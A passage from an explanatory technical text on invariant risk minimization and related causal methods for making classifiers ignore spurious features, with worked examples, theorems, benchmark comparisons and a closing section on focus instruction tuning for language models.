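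*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to data from several sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals. A model can recognize the hospital from its jargon, as the networks trained by Zech and colleagues did from X-rays. In the paper's setting, a robust model's prediction should be independent of the source $Z$ given the label $Y$, or $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. The paper compares ERM with 17 other methods on three datasets (drug abuse in clinical notes, deaths in hospital and hate speech) after reversing the link between source and label.

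Accuracy for the worst group averaged 0.57 with ERM, 0.65 when the researchers balanced the data by discarding examples, and 0.64 when they repeated examples from the smaller groups. IRM scored 0.59, and a method that trains directly towards the conditional criterion scored 0.56. So even when the right criterion is known from theory, training a network to satisfy it can be harder than removing the correlation from the data. Balancing also has limits, because a variable with hundreds of rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, leaves too few examples of each combination.

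### Reading the relation from the data

Someone still has to find out which causal relation holds. Data can show whether an attribute is related to the label at all. Under special conditions they can also distinguish the other three relations, provided that the analyst knows which environment each example came from. Kaur and colleagues assume that the dataset records every attribute, that all those correlated with the label have the same kind of relation to it, and that the core features do not vary with the environment. The test then has three steps:

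1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attributes, the relation is selection.
2. If not, but the input is independent of the environment given the attributes and the label, the relation is causal.
3. If neither holds, the relation is confounding.

If the core features vary with the environment, as with the toys, observed data can't show which of the three relations holds, so a person has to specify it. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is easier than supplying a full causal graph, and that people can often infer the relation from how the data were collected. In one language dataset, for example, annotators who wrote sentences to contradict a given statement often used words like "not", so the label caused the negation.

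Other cases are less clear. Kaur and colleagues mention medical data in which patients who were lying down were more likely to be ill, and they classify position as confounded. But serious illness could also be why a patient was lying down, which would make the relation causal. If the core features cause the label, these two readings require opposite conditions.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to remove the need for a person's answer. Their method, SaCRL, starts from three possible causal structures, each with its own independence condition. During training it measures how badly the model's representation violates each condition and gives more weight to the least violated one. The idea is that a model can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, while satisfying a wrong one means discarding useful information. SaCRL needs environment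 labels and assumes a short list of candidate structures, so it does not contradict the theorem about pooled data from Lin and colleagues.

In simulations with 5,000 examples, SaCRL chose the right causal structure at least 95% of the time. On data generated from published causal networks, including one for medical diagnosis, it did so between 75% and 95% of the time. On Colored MNIST, it chose the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, but its test accuracy was only 45.2%, which is better than ERM's 27.2% but worse than guessing. A rival method that assumed the anti-causal structure from the start scored 10.3%, so imposing the right condition was not enough for good accuracy there either.

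SaCRL also needs environments that differ in several ways, including how the inputs are distributed for a given label and how the label depends on the input. Behnam and Wang tried it on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. None of the three conditions held exactly, so the method could only pick the closest. The task was the same each time, but the method picked the anti-causal structure when they held out the paintings or the sketches, and a confounded one when they held out the photographs or the cartoons.

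## Invariance across environments and invariant risk minimization

A developer who cannot list the features a model should ignore may still know which hospital or year each example came from. This information is useful because the relation between a label and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, a property called causal invariance. If the relation between a cue and a diagnosis varies across hospitals, the cue can't be the whole cause of the diagnosis, unless the hospitals also differ in how the diagnosis comes about.

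### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a statistical procedure. They assume that some set of variables $S^*$ determines the label $Y$ in the same way in every environment $e$:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e).$$

The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The variables themselves can have a different distribution in each environment. The procedure has three steps:

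1. For every possible set of variables, test whether the label depends on that set in the same way in all environments.
2. Discard every set that fails.
3. Report only the variables that belong to all the remaining sets.

One of their applications compares gene activity in two environments, ordinary yeast and strains that each lack one gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more in the altered strains. Among samples with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the two environments no longer differed significantly. YPL273W therefore passes the test as a possible cause of YMR321C's activity.

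If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false causes. This is because $S^*$ passes its test with a probability of at least 95%, and when it does, no variable outside $S^*$ can belong to every set that passes. In 100 simulated settings, the procedure's error rate stayed at about 5% or lower, while every rival method had a rate of 40% or more in some settings.

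The procedure may still miss true causes. With data from a single environment, it returns no variables. It would also return none on Colored MNIST, even given shape and colour as ready-made variables. Shape alone passes the test, but so does the empty set, because the two labels are about equally common in both training environments. No variable is in both sets, so the result is empty.

The most important assumption is that no environment intervenes on the label. Peters and colleagues do not need to know what differs between environments, as long as the differences do not change the mechanism that produces the label. They could check this for the yeast because they knew which gene each strain lacked and could leave out any strain missing the target gene. This is harder to check in hospital data. If one hospital diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and another requires a laboratory test, the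 same illness can receive different labels, and even the true causes can fail the invariance test. The basic version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the label and its causes.

### One cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues explain their own approach with a small regression problem. One variable, $X_1$, causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes another, $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1).$$

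Here $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is normal noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. An analyst can predict $Y$ from either variable or both, and the best coefficients are as follows.

| Variables used | Best coefficients | When $\sigma^2 = 10$ | When $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
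| Both | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a fixed amount of noise, so it becomes more useful relative to $X_1$ as $\sigma^2$ rises. The differences in the table are small, but with enough data an analyst could detect them without knowing which variable is the cause.

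ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives a coefficient of 1/16 to $X_1$ and 15/16 to $X_2$. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, much lower than the errors of 10 and 20 for the regression on $X_1$. But the regression on $X_1$ is better if $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1, where its error is 0.1 and the ERM rule's is 0.88. It is also better if something interferes with $X_2$. For example, if a broken sensor reports $X_2$ as one million, the ERM rule's prediction will be wrong by over 900,000, while the regression on $X_1$ is unaffected. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any such change to $X_1$ or $X_2$, and only the regression on $X_1$ has a bounded error across all of them.

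Invariant causal prediction fails on this problem because it requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ leaves errors with variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the procedure rejects the true cause. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the requirement so that only the expected value of $Y$ given its causes has to stay the same.

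### The IRM objective

Searching through sets of variables is also impractical for images. The number of sets doubles with each added variable, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. A single pixel is also not a meaningful cause, since causes are things like the shape of a digit, which the model has to work out from many pixels.

IRM therefore learns its own features. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

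$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The constraint requires that retraining the classifier on the same features in any one environment would not improve it there. For common losses, this means that the expected label for a given value of the features is the same in every environment. In Colored MNIST, this holds for shape but not for colour. A representation that discards the whole image also satisfies the constraint, but the sum penalises its poor predictions.

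### From IRM to IRMv1

This objective is hard to optimize because checking the constraint for a single $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in several steps into a practical version, IRMv1.

The first step is to replace the constraint with a penalty, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ and added to the loss. The model can now break the constraint if the gain in accuracy is large enough, and someone has to choose $\lambda$.

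The penalty has to measure how far $w$ is from the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues restrict $w$ to linear classifiers so that they can write down the best one exactly. They measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution, rather than the distance between its coefficients and those of the best classifier. To see why, suppose that the representation in the regression example consists of $X_1$ and $c$ times $X_2$. As $c$ shrinks, the best classifier needs an ever larger coefficient on the second feature. A penalty based on distance therefore grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero, then drops to zero when $c$ is exactly zero, so gradual training would move away from the right answer, $c = 0$. For a classifier that uses only the first feature, the penalty they chose is $c^2\sigma^4$, which falls smoothly to zero. However, a linear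 test can miss nonlinear differences between environments, so some models that are not invariant receive no penalty.

There is still a loophole. A model can shrink its features and enlarge its classifier by the same factor, which leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty as small as it likes. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ produces the prediction by itself. The penalty then depends only on whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss:

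$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

The gradient $\nabla$ is the rate at which the loss changes as $w$ moves away from 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for linear models, this gradient is zero in every environment if the predictor is invariant. But testing for a zero gradient imposes only one equation per environment, however many weights the model has. In the regression example, one environment leaves an ellipse of possible coefficients. Adding the second environment leaves just two solutions, the regression on $X_1$ and a rule that always predicts zero, and the loss term rules out the latter. A model with more weights generally needs more environments.

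In Colored MNIST, a rule that follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment, where colour is right 80% of the time, so scaling its output down would reduce the loss. In the second environment colour is right 90% of the time, so scaling the output up would reduce the loss. The gradients of the loss with respect to this scale are about 0.087 and −0.087, and they do not cancel because the penalty squares them. A rule that follows shape with 75% confidence has a gradient of zero in both environments. The penalty on colour is small, however, and the shape rule has the lower total objective only when $\lambda$ is above about 19.

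The final objective is also non-convex, so training can settle on different solutions depending on where it starts. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting classifier as only "approximately locally optimal" in the training environments. Its alternative method trains a separate classifier for each environment, updating them in turn, and averages them to make predictions. The classifiers need not be linear.

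### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST ten times with each method and reported these average accuracies.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost 16.6 points of training accuracy but gained almost 50 points when the colours reversed, even though nobody had specified colour as the feature to ignore. It did not completely remove the influence of colour, and remained about six points behind a network trained on images without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images with very confident predictions for the penalty to detect small differences between the environments.

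"Invariant Risk Minimization" also tests versions of the regression example with ten causes and ten effects, sometimes scrambled together or influenced by a hidden variable. IRM's coefficients were more accurate than those of ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups. Invariant causal prediction, which is usually conservative, rejected most of the true causes.

The theoretical guarantee requires more training environments than the experiments used. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all valid environments if there are at least $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features in the representation. With 20 inputs and ten features, that is 12 environments, but the simulations used three and Colored MNIST used two.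 Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks, and researchers soon began studying the difficulties of using IRM with these models.

### Dividing the data is a causal claim

IRM has no step in which a person names a spurious feature, but someone still has to supply the environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling the data destroys the information needed to do this. If someone shuffles the regression data and splits them into two random halves, every set of variables has the same best coefficients in both halves, apart from chance, so every rule looks stable. Invariant causal prediction would usually report nothing, so the analyst would at least have a warning, but IRM would return roughly the same model as ERM.

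A useful division into environments separates data that differ in some way that doesn't affect how the label arises from its causes. Whoever divides the data by hospital is claiming that the differences between hospitals are incidental to the task. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), which looks for the words in a review that justify its rating, suggests using the brand of beer as the environment, because some brands look better and others taste better. This assumes that the brand has no direct effect on the rating, which would be false if reviewers gave a favourite brand an extra star for the same description.

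A false claim of this kind can make IRM discard the core feature. Suppose two people labelled the Colored MNIST digits, one mislabelling 10% of them and the other 40%. Each digit's colour was then chosen to match its final label, with a 15% error rate for both annotators. An analyst divides the data by annotator, which seems sensible.

| Environment | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
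|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 90% | 85% |
| Careless annotator | 60% | 85% |
| Both, in equal parts | 75% | 85% |

The bottom row matches the pooled training data of the original Colored MNIST, but now colour is stable and shape is not. The IRM objective would select colour, and the model would be right 10% of the time when the colours reversed. IRM fails here because the annotator affects the label directly. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in a numerical outcome to vary because this doesn't change its expected value, but more mistakes in a yes-or-no label change the expected label for a given shape. Invariant causal prediction would again select no features, because the empty set also passes its test.

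An even more extreme division reverses the ideal split of Creager and colleagues, sorting the images by whether shape, rather than colour, matches the label. Colour then looks perfectly stable. Peters and colleagues rule out any split based on the label or its effects. They allow splits by a variable known not to be an effect of the label, for example because it comes earlier in time, provided the analyst has included all the label's direct causes. The annotator also comes before the label but is one of its direct causes, so an analyst who includes only shape doesn't meet this condition. The training images don't show which variables are causes or effects of the label, so the analyst has to know how the labels were produced.

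The range of environments where the model must work also affects whether the core feature is the best choice. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, consider a model that identifies animals in photographs. If every photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background always adds information, so a model that ignores it is not optimal. If some photographs are taken in a studio with an empty background, the animal's appearance can be the right feature to rely on. If some are taken in complete darkness, even the animal's appearance no longer has a stable relation to the label.

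Lopez-Paz (2026) returns to this problem in *Against All Likelihood*, seven years after he and his colleagues proposed IRM. He quotes the philosopher Federica Russo, who writes that there is no "golden recipe" for selecting environments. He says that human operators currently make most of these choices, and that they build their beliefs about what should stay the same into the data they select, alter or generate.

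Recent experiments with text show how much those beliefs can contribute. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, using short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the association was reversed in the test. Across ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. But the researchers made the environments differ in gender because they already regarded gender as the shortcut. With the same gender labels, they could have balanced the data instead.

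IRM has helped less when the environments were not designed for it. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM brought little benefit when the environments were genres of text. It helped more when researchers built two environments, with a known bias more common in one than in the other.

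## When invariant risk minimization fails

IRM can fail even on sensibly divided data. Since 2019, theorists have found several separate ways this can happen. Distinguishing them helps because a better optimizer can fix one but not another.

### Too few environments

The sharpest result uses the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which the environmental features, unlike the invariant ones, can change between environments. Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of environmental features. If the inputs are a linear mixture of the features and the model is linear too, then, apart from some degenerate cases, the IRM objective selects the best invariant predictor only if

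$$E > d_e.$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data from every environment, so collecting more photographs in the same places would not help.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can accept spurious features when it has too few training environments. Suppose a model scores photographs of cows and camels for grass and for blue sky, and both scores have random noise with variance 1. In one country, cow photographs average 3 for grass and 1 for sky, and camel photographs average −3 and −1. In a second country, the averages are 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Neither score has a stable relation to the label. But the sum of the two scores averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, with the same noise, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in both. IRM would therefore accept the sum as invariant, although it consists entirely of background.

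A third country where cows average 1 on both scores would expose the problem, because the sum would average only 2 there. No other weighted combination of grass and sky works in all three countries either. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the environmental features must satisfy. As long as there are at least as many weights as equations, some combination will usually satisfy them all. With 100 environmental features and ten environments, 91 independent combinations remain.

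IRM favours these stable-looking combinations of environmental features because they add information about the label, and it searches for the rule with the lowest training loss among those that pass its test. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a rule based only on environmental features can pass the test. Such a rule makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in any training environment where its features separate the labels well enough.

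With 20 inputs, ten of them invariant, the theorem requires 11 environments, one fewer than the formula from Arjovsky and colleagues, and ten are provably too few. Colored MNIST has enough by this count, with two training environments and one unstable feature, colour, though it doesn't fit the Gaussian model exactly. Datasets of ordinary photographs probably don't have enough, since a background can vary in hundreds of ways and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct places.

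### Models that only look invariant

For nonlinear models, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on nearly all the training data and badly elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its cases.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
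3. Outside them, use all the features, exactly as ERM would.

In high dimensions the balls can be tight. With 1,000 environmental features, a ball with a radius 22% larger than the typical distance from the centre leaves out fewer than one training case in ten trillion. The IRM penalty averages over the training data, so these cases barely affect it. The predictor is identical to the best invariant one on all the others.

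If a new environment's averages are far from those of all the old ones, almost all of its data falls outside the balls around the old averages, where the predictor behaves like one trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM). If the environmental features also reverse strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

This theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. A network trained by small steps from a random start may be unlikely to learn a rule that switches abruptly at the edge of the data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the construction also requires environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, every kind of digit appears in both colours in every environment, only in different proportions, so there is no empty region where a model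 could behave differently. The problem is more likely with photographs from two hospitals that use different scanners.

### What the practical version lets through

The penalty in IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization, measures only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show how limited this check is, using a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's shape and differs from the label at rate $\alpha$. The other, $X_2$, stands for colour and differs from the label at rate $\beta$.

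In their example, $\alpha$ is 0.1 in every environment, while $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The table compares ERM, true IRM and the relaxed version, which requires the IRMv1 penalty to be exactly zero. The loss is half the squared error.

| | ERM | True IRM | Relaxed IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when shape and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
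| Prediction when shape indicates +1 and colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in training, colour disagreement 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in training, colour disagreement 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss in the test, colour disagreement 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The relaxed version relies on colour more than ERM does and has the highest test loss of the three. The three predictors differ in confidence but give the same yes-or-no answers, because the sign of the prediction always follows shape, so each is 90% accurate in every environment. In the test environment, when shape and colour indicate the same label, that label is right only half the time, yet the relaxed predictor outputs 0.96.

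Some algebra shows where this predictor comes from. Write it as $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and let $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b = 1-2\beta$, which measure how strongly each bit goes with the label. Rescaling $f$ cannot reduce the loss exactly when the average of $f^2$ equals the average of $fY$, or

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2.$$

The equation has to hold for both training values of $b$, so the terms containing $b$ must match on their own, which gives $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is to ignore colour, with $w_2 = 0$. Then $w_1$ is either $a$, which is the true IRM solution, or 0, which predicts nothing. The other way is to set $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, which leads to two more solutions:

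$$w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

For $a = 0.8$, these weights are 0.625 on shape and 0.33 or −0.33 on colour. The solution with the positive colour weight has a lower training loss than true IRM, so the relaxed version selects it.

The predictor passes because its errors offset one another. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when both bits indicate $+1$ and 0.385 when only shape does. The predictor outputs 0.956, which is slightly too high, and 0.294, which is too low. A single multiplier can't correct both. True IRM allows a separate correction for each output, so it would reject this predictor.

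Adding more environments doesn't help here, because once the equation holds for two values of $b$, it holds for all of them. The relaxed version still gives the same predictor as long as colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time in every training environment. Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't help either, because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM predictor towards the relaxed one and makes it rely more on colour.

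The extra solutions exist only if $a^2$ is above 1/2. For a useful shape feature, this means shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time, so the failure occurs when the core feature is fairly accurate. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is wrong 25% of the time, so the dataset that made IRM well known happened to avoid the problem. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found similar failures when shape was wrong less than about 7.7% of the time.

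Neural networks trained on coloured digits with the same disagreement rates did about as badly with IRMv1 as with ERM, rather than worse. The theory describes these networks only roughly, because they had to recognise the digits from pixels and training did not reach the exact minimum of the objective.

Even true IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one feature is invariant. For example, a medical test may be equally reliable in every hospital but rarely used in some. Its result counts as an invariant feature because its relation to the disease never changes. If the training hospitals all use the test often, a rule based on it can have a lower training loss than a rule based on a symptom that doctors always record. At a hospital that never uses the test, the first rule has no result to work from. Kamath and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind, in which the invariant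 predictor with the lowest training loss is no better in the worst case than always predicting zero.

### Finite data and memorized labels

All of these examples assume the learner knows the exact frequencies in each environment. In a finite sample, even a perfectly stable feature appears to vary slightly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which shape disagreed with the label at a rate of 0.25 and changed the rates to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similar small changes for colour. Errors of half a percentage point are typical for samples of about 7,500 images. The relaxed version then returned the predictor that always outputs zero, because no other predictor satisfied its equations exactly.

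IRMv1 is more tolerant of small violations because it uses a penalty instead of a strict requirement. While the penalty was weak, its results on the slightly altered environments were similar to those on the exact ones, but it abruptly switched to predicting zero as the penalty grew. The right penalty weight depends on the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

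*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives a sufficient sample size for a version of IRM that allows a small violation, $\epsilon$, of the invariance constraint. For linear models with suitable environments, this sample size grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, and the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones shrinks as $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving that distance therefore takes 16 times as much data. When the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in its causes, the number of environments must also grow, roughly as the number of inputs to the power $p$. With 20 inputs and a quadratic relation, that means on the order of 400 environments.

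Large networks can make the penalty useless by memorizing the training labels. With squared error, the penalty depends on the average of $f(x)\,(f(x) - y)$ in each environment. If the network outputs the given label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones, $f(x) - y$ and the penalty are both zero, regardless of which features the network uses for new images. Logistic loss has the same weakness, since the penalty approaches zero as the network becomes very confident in the memorized labels. This was less of a risk in the original experiments, because Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks for 501 steps and penalized large weights, which left little opportunity to memorize noise.

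### When invariance has nothing to add

IRM can have no advantage over ERM even when a spurious correlation varies between environments. This happens under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the whole input and the label does not. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data, assuming that every environment contains every kind of input and that the model class includes the correct rule.

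The researchers made several versions of Colored MNIST to test this. In the covariate-shift version, the label always matches the digit, the colour is assigned at random, and they keep each image with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches its label. Colour then agrees with the label as often as in the original dataset, but a model that can recognize the digit gains nothing from the colour. ERM and IRM performed similarly on this version.

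IRM did much better than ERM on the original version, where the label influences the colour. It also helped in a version with a hidden common cause, where the noise that flips a label also influences the colour. In that version, ERM misclassified about 70% of the test images and IRM about 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

Because of these results, the fictional students' dispute about causal direction matters in practice. Ahuja and colleagues note that datasets of human-labelled images may contain no anti-causal features, because the annotator reads the label from the image. If so, the background adds no information about the label once the model has recognized the animal, and the theory gives no reason to expect IRM to beat ERM. A network can still fail on a cow on a beach, either because the training data contain no such picture or because grass is easier to detect than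 a cow, but IRM's guarantees don't address either problem.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, ran its best-known practical test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. They gave each method the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods available.

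Their ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on the PACS images. Part of that lead probably came from more varied data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work on PACS had used. The comparison among the nine methods is fairer because they all used the same network and augmentation.

IRM's measured performance depends on how its settings, such as the weight of the penalty, are chosen. The test environment is supposed to be unknown, so the settings should be chosen without it. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original Colored MNIST experiments chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and ERM's arbitrarily, which favours IRM. Choosing by accuracy in the training environments works against IRM, because it rewards models that follow colour. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou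 and colleagues, 2022), that choice left IRMv1 with 9.9% accuracy on the reversed colours, compared with 10.0% for ERM, so IRM lost its advantage on the dataset used to showcase it.

Chen and colleagues also compared methods on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark with more realistic shifts. The last column shows Pareto IRM, their repaired version of IRM. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | Pareto IRM |
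|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides (accuracy, %) | 70.3 | 64.2 | 74.0 |
| Toxic comments (worst-group accuracy, %) | 56.0 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Land use in satellite images (worst-group accuracy, %) | 32.3 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Animals photographed by wildlife cameras (F1 score averaged over species) | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.9 |
| Wealth estimated from satellite images (worst-group correlation) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
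| Genetic treatments in images of cells (accuracy, %) | 29.9 | 8.2 | 28.8 |

ERM beat IRMv1 on five of the six datasets, though results on the tissue slides varied so much between runs that the difference there means little. The exception was the toxic comments dataset, where groups are based on mentions of demographic identities. Someone had therefore already identified the suspected spurious feature, as in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments with gender and professions.

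Recent evidence is similarly mixed. In Tan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, IRM did only slightly better than ERM and worse than simply balancing the data. Salaudeen and colleagues object that most popular benchmarks lack harmful shifts. This weakens the older results as evidence against IRM, but it applies less to Tan and colleagues' comparison, which deliberately reversed the correlation.

### Repairs to the objective and to the optimizer

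Chen and colleagues begin with the two-bit counterexample, where the relaxed predictor has a lower training loss than true IRM and both have a penalty of zero. No weighting of these two terms can select true IRM, so they add a third term that penalizes unequal losses across environments. The relaxed predictor has losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in the two training environments, while true IRM has 0.18 in both, so the new term favours true IRM. They prove that the added term removes the extra solutions for every disagreement rate in the two-bit problem.

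Their method also uses an optimizer that adjusts the weights of the three terms during training to seek a Pareto optimal solution, where no term can improve without another getting worse. On coloured digits with the rates from the counterexample, accuracy in the test environment was 73.3% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv1, 82.9% for a method that uses only the equal-loss penalty, and 83.7% for Pareto IRM. Most of the improvement over IRMv1 seems to come from the equal-loss penalty. Pareto IRM also beat IRMv1 on all six WILDS datasets and ERM on four.

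Pareto IRM repairs the relaxation and the optimization, but it does not identify which features are causal. Its new penalty also assumes that the core features predict equally well in every environment. In the regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, predicting from the true cause gives twice the error in one environment as in the other, so this penalty would penalize the causal predictor. Pareto IRM also still needs many environments, since the theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues extend to objectives that penalize unequal losses.

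IRM requires the average label to be the same across environments for any given prediction. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) reverses this condition with a criterion called MRI, which requires the average prediction to be the same across environments for any given label. Its practical version requires only that the average of $fY$ be equal in every environment. In the two-bit problem that average is $a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$, which can be equal for two values of $b$ only if $w_2$ is zero. The condition is linear, so the extra solutions do not arise.

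On a dataset of wave patterns, MRI reached 86% test accuracy, the same as a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. ERM reached 50%, and IRMv1 reached 52% with the usual penalty and 77% with a solver that enforces constraints more gradually. On the original Colored MNIST, the same solver raised IRMv1 from 23% to 66%, about level with MRI, so some of IRM's failures come from optimization. A model can also be accurate and still depend on colour. On a version with more reliable digits, IRMv1 and MRI were 91% and 90% accurate with that solver, but their test losses were 0.47 and 0.29.

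MRI has its own causal assumptions, which require the labels and the invariant features to be distributed the same way in every environment. The pneumonia data from Zech and colleagues would violate this, because the label was far more common at one hospital than at the other. For linear models, the guarantee still requires more environments than spurious features. Huh and Baidya report no significant improvement over ERM on the wildlife-camera photographs from Beery and colleagues or on VLCS, another image benchmark. They suggest that the environments in these datasets overlap too little.

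Neither repair helps if the causal relation itself differs between environments. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example with two causes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one effect, $x_3$:

$$y = x_1 + c\,x_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_3 = y + \text{noise},$$

where $c$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. In language, $x_2$ might be a word that is a compliment in one community and an insult in another. IRM discards it because its effect changes, and keeps only $x_1$. If someone first groups the environments by the value of $c$, IRM can keep both causes within each group and still discard $x_3$. When $x_2$ and the noise in $y$ have equal variance, this halves the mean squared error.

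Unlike the other repairs, this one can use the missing causal information, but a person has to supply it. Ten environments can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each added environment, so Choraria and colleagues rely on outside information, such as which community or period a text comes from, to choose the split. The user also needs to know which group a new case belongs to. Splitting leaves fewer environments in each group, which makes it easier for a combination of unstable features to pass as invariant there.

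## Steering by features that a user names

A developer who already believes that a model should ignore gender can name that feature and try to make the model ignore it, without using an algorithm to search for unstable features. With a language model, this can be as simple as adding a sentence to the prompt, but the instruction does not always work. GPT-3 kept using sentiment when Si and colleagues instructed it to use punctuation.

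### Focus Instruction Tuning

Lamb and colleagues' method, Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT), trains models to follow instructions about which features to use. It adds a second instruction to the usual task description, telling the model to focus on one feature, ignore another, or do both. Their project page gives the example of a user who adds "Answer this question without using gender stereotypes" to a prompt.

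Before training, the developer decides which feature is core, which is spurious, and which answer each one implies. Take a film review that praises the film but contains a keyword that the developer has paired with the negative label. The correct answer during training then depends on the instruction:

| Focus instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Positive |
| Focus on the sentiment | Positive |
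| Ignore the keyword | Positive |
| Focus on the sentiment and ignore the keyword | Positive |
| Focus on the keyword | Negative |
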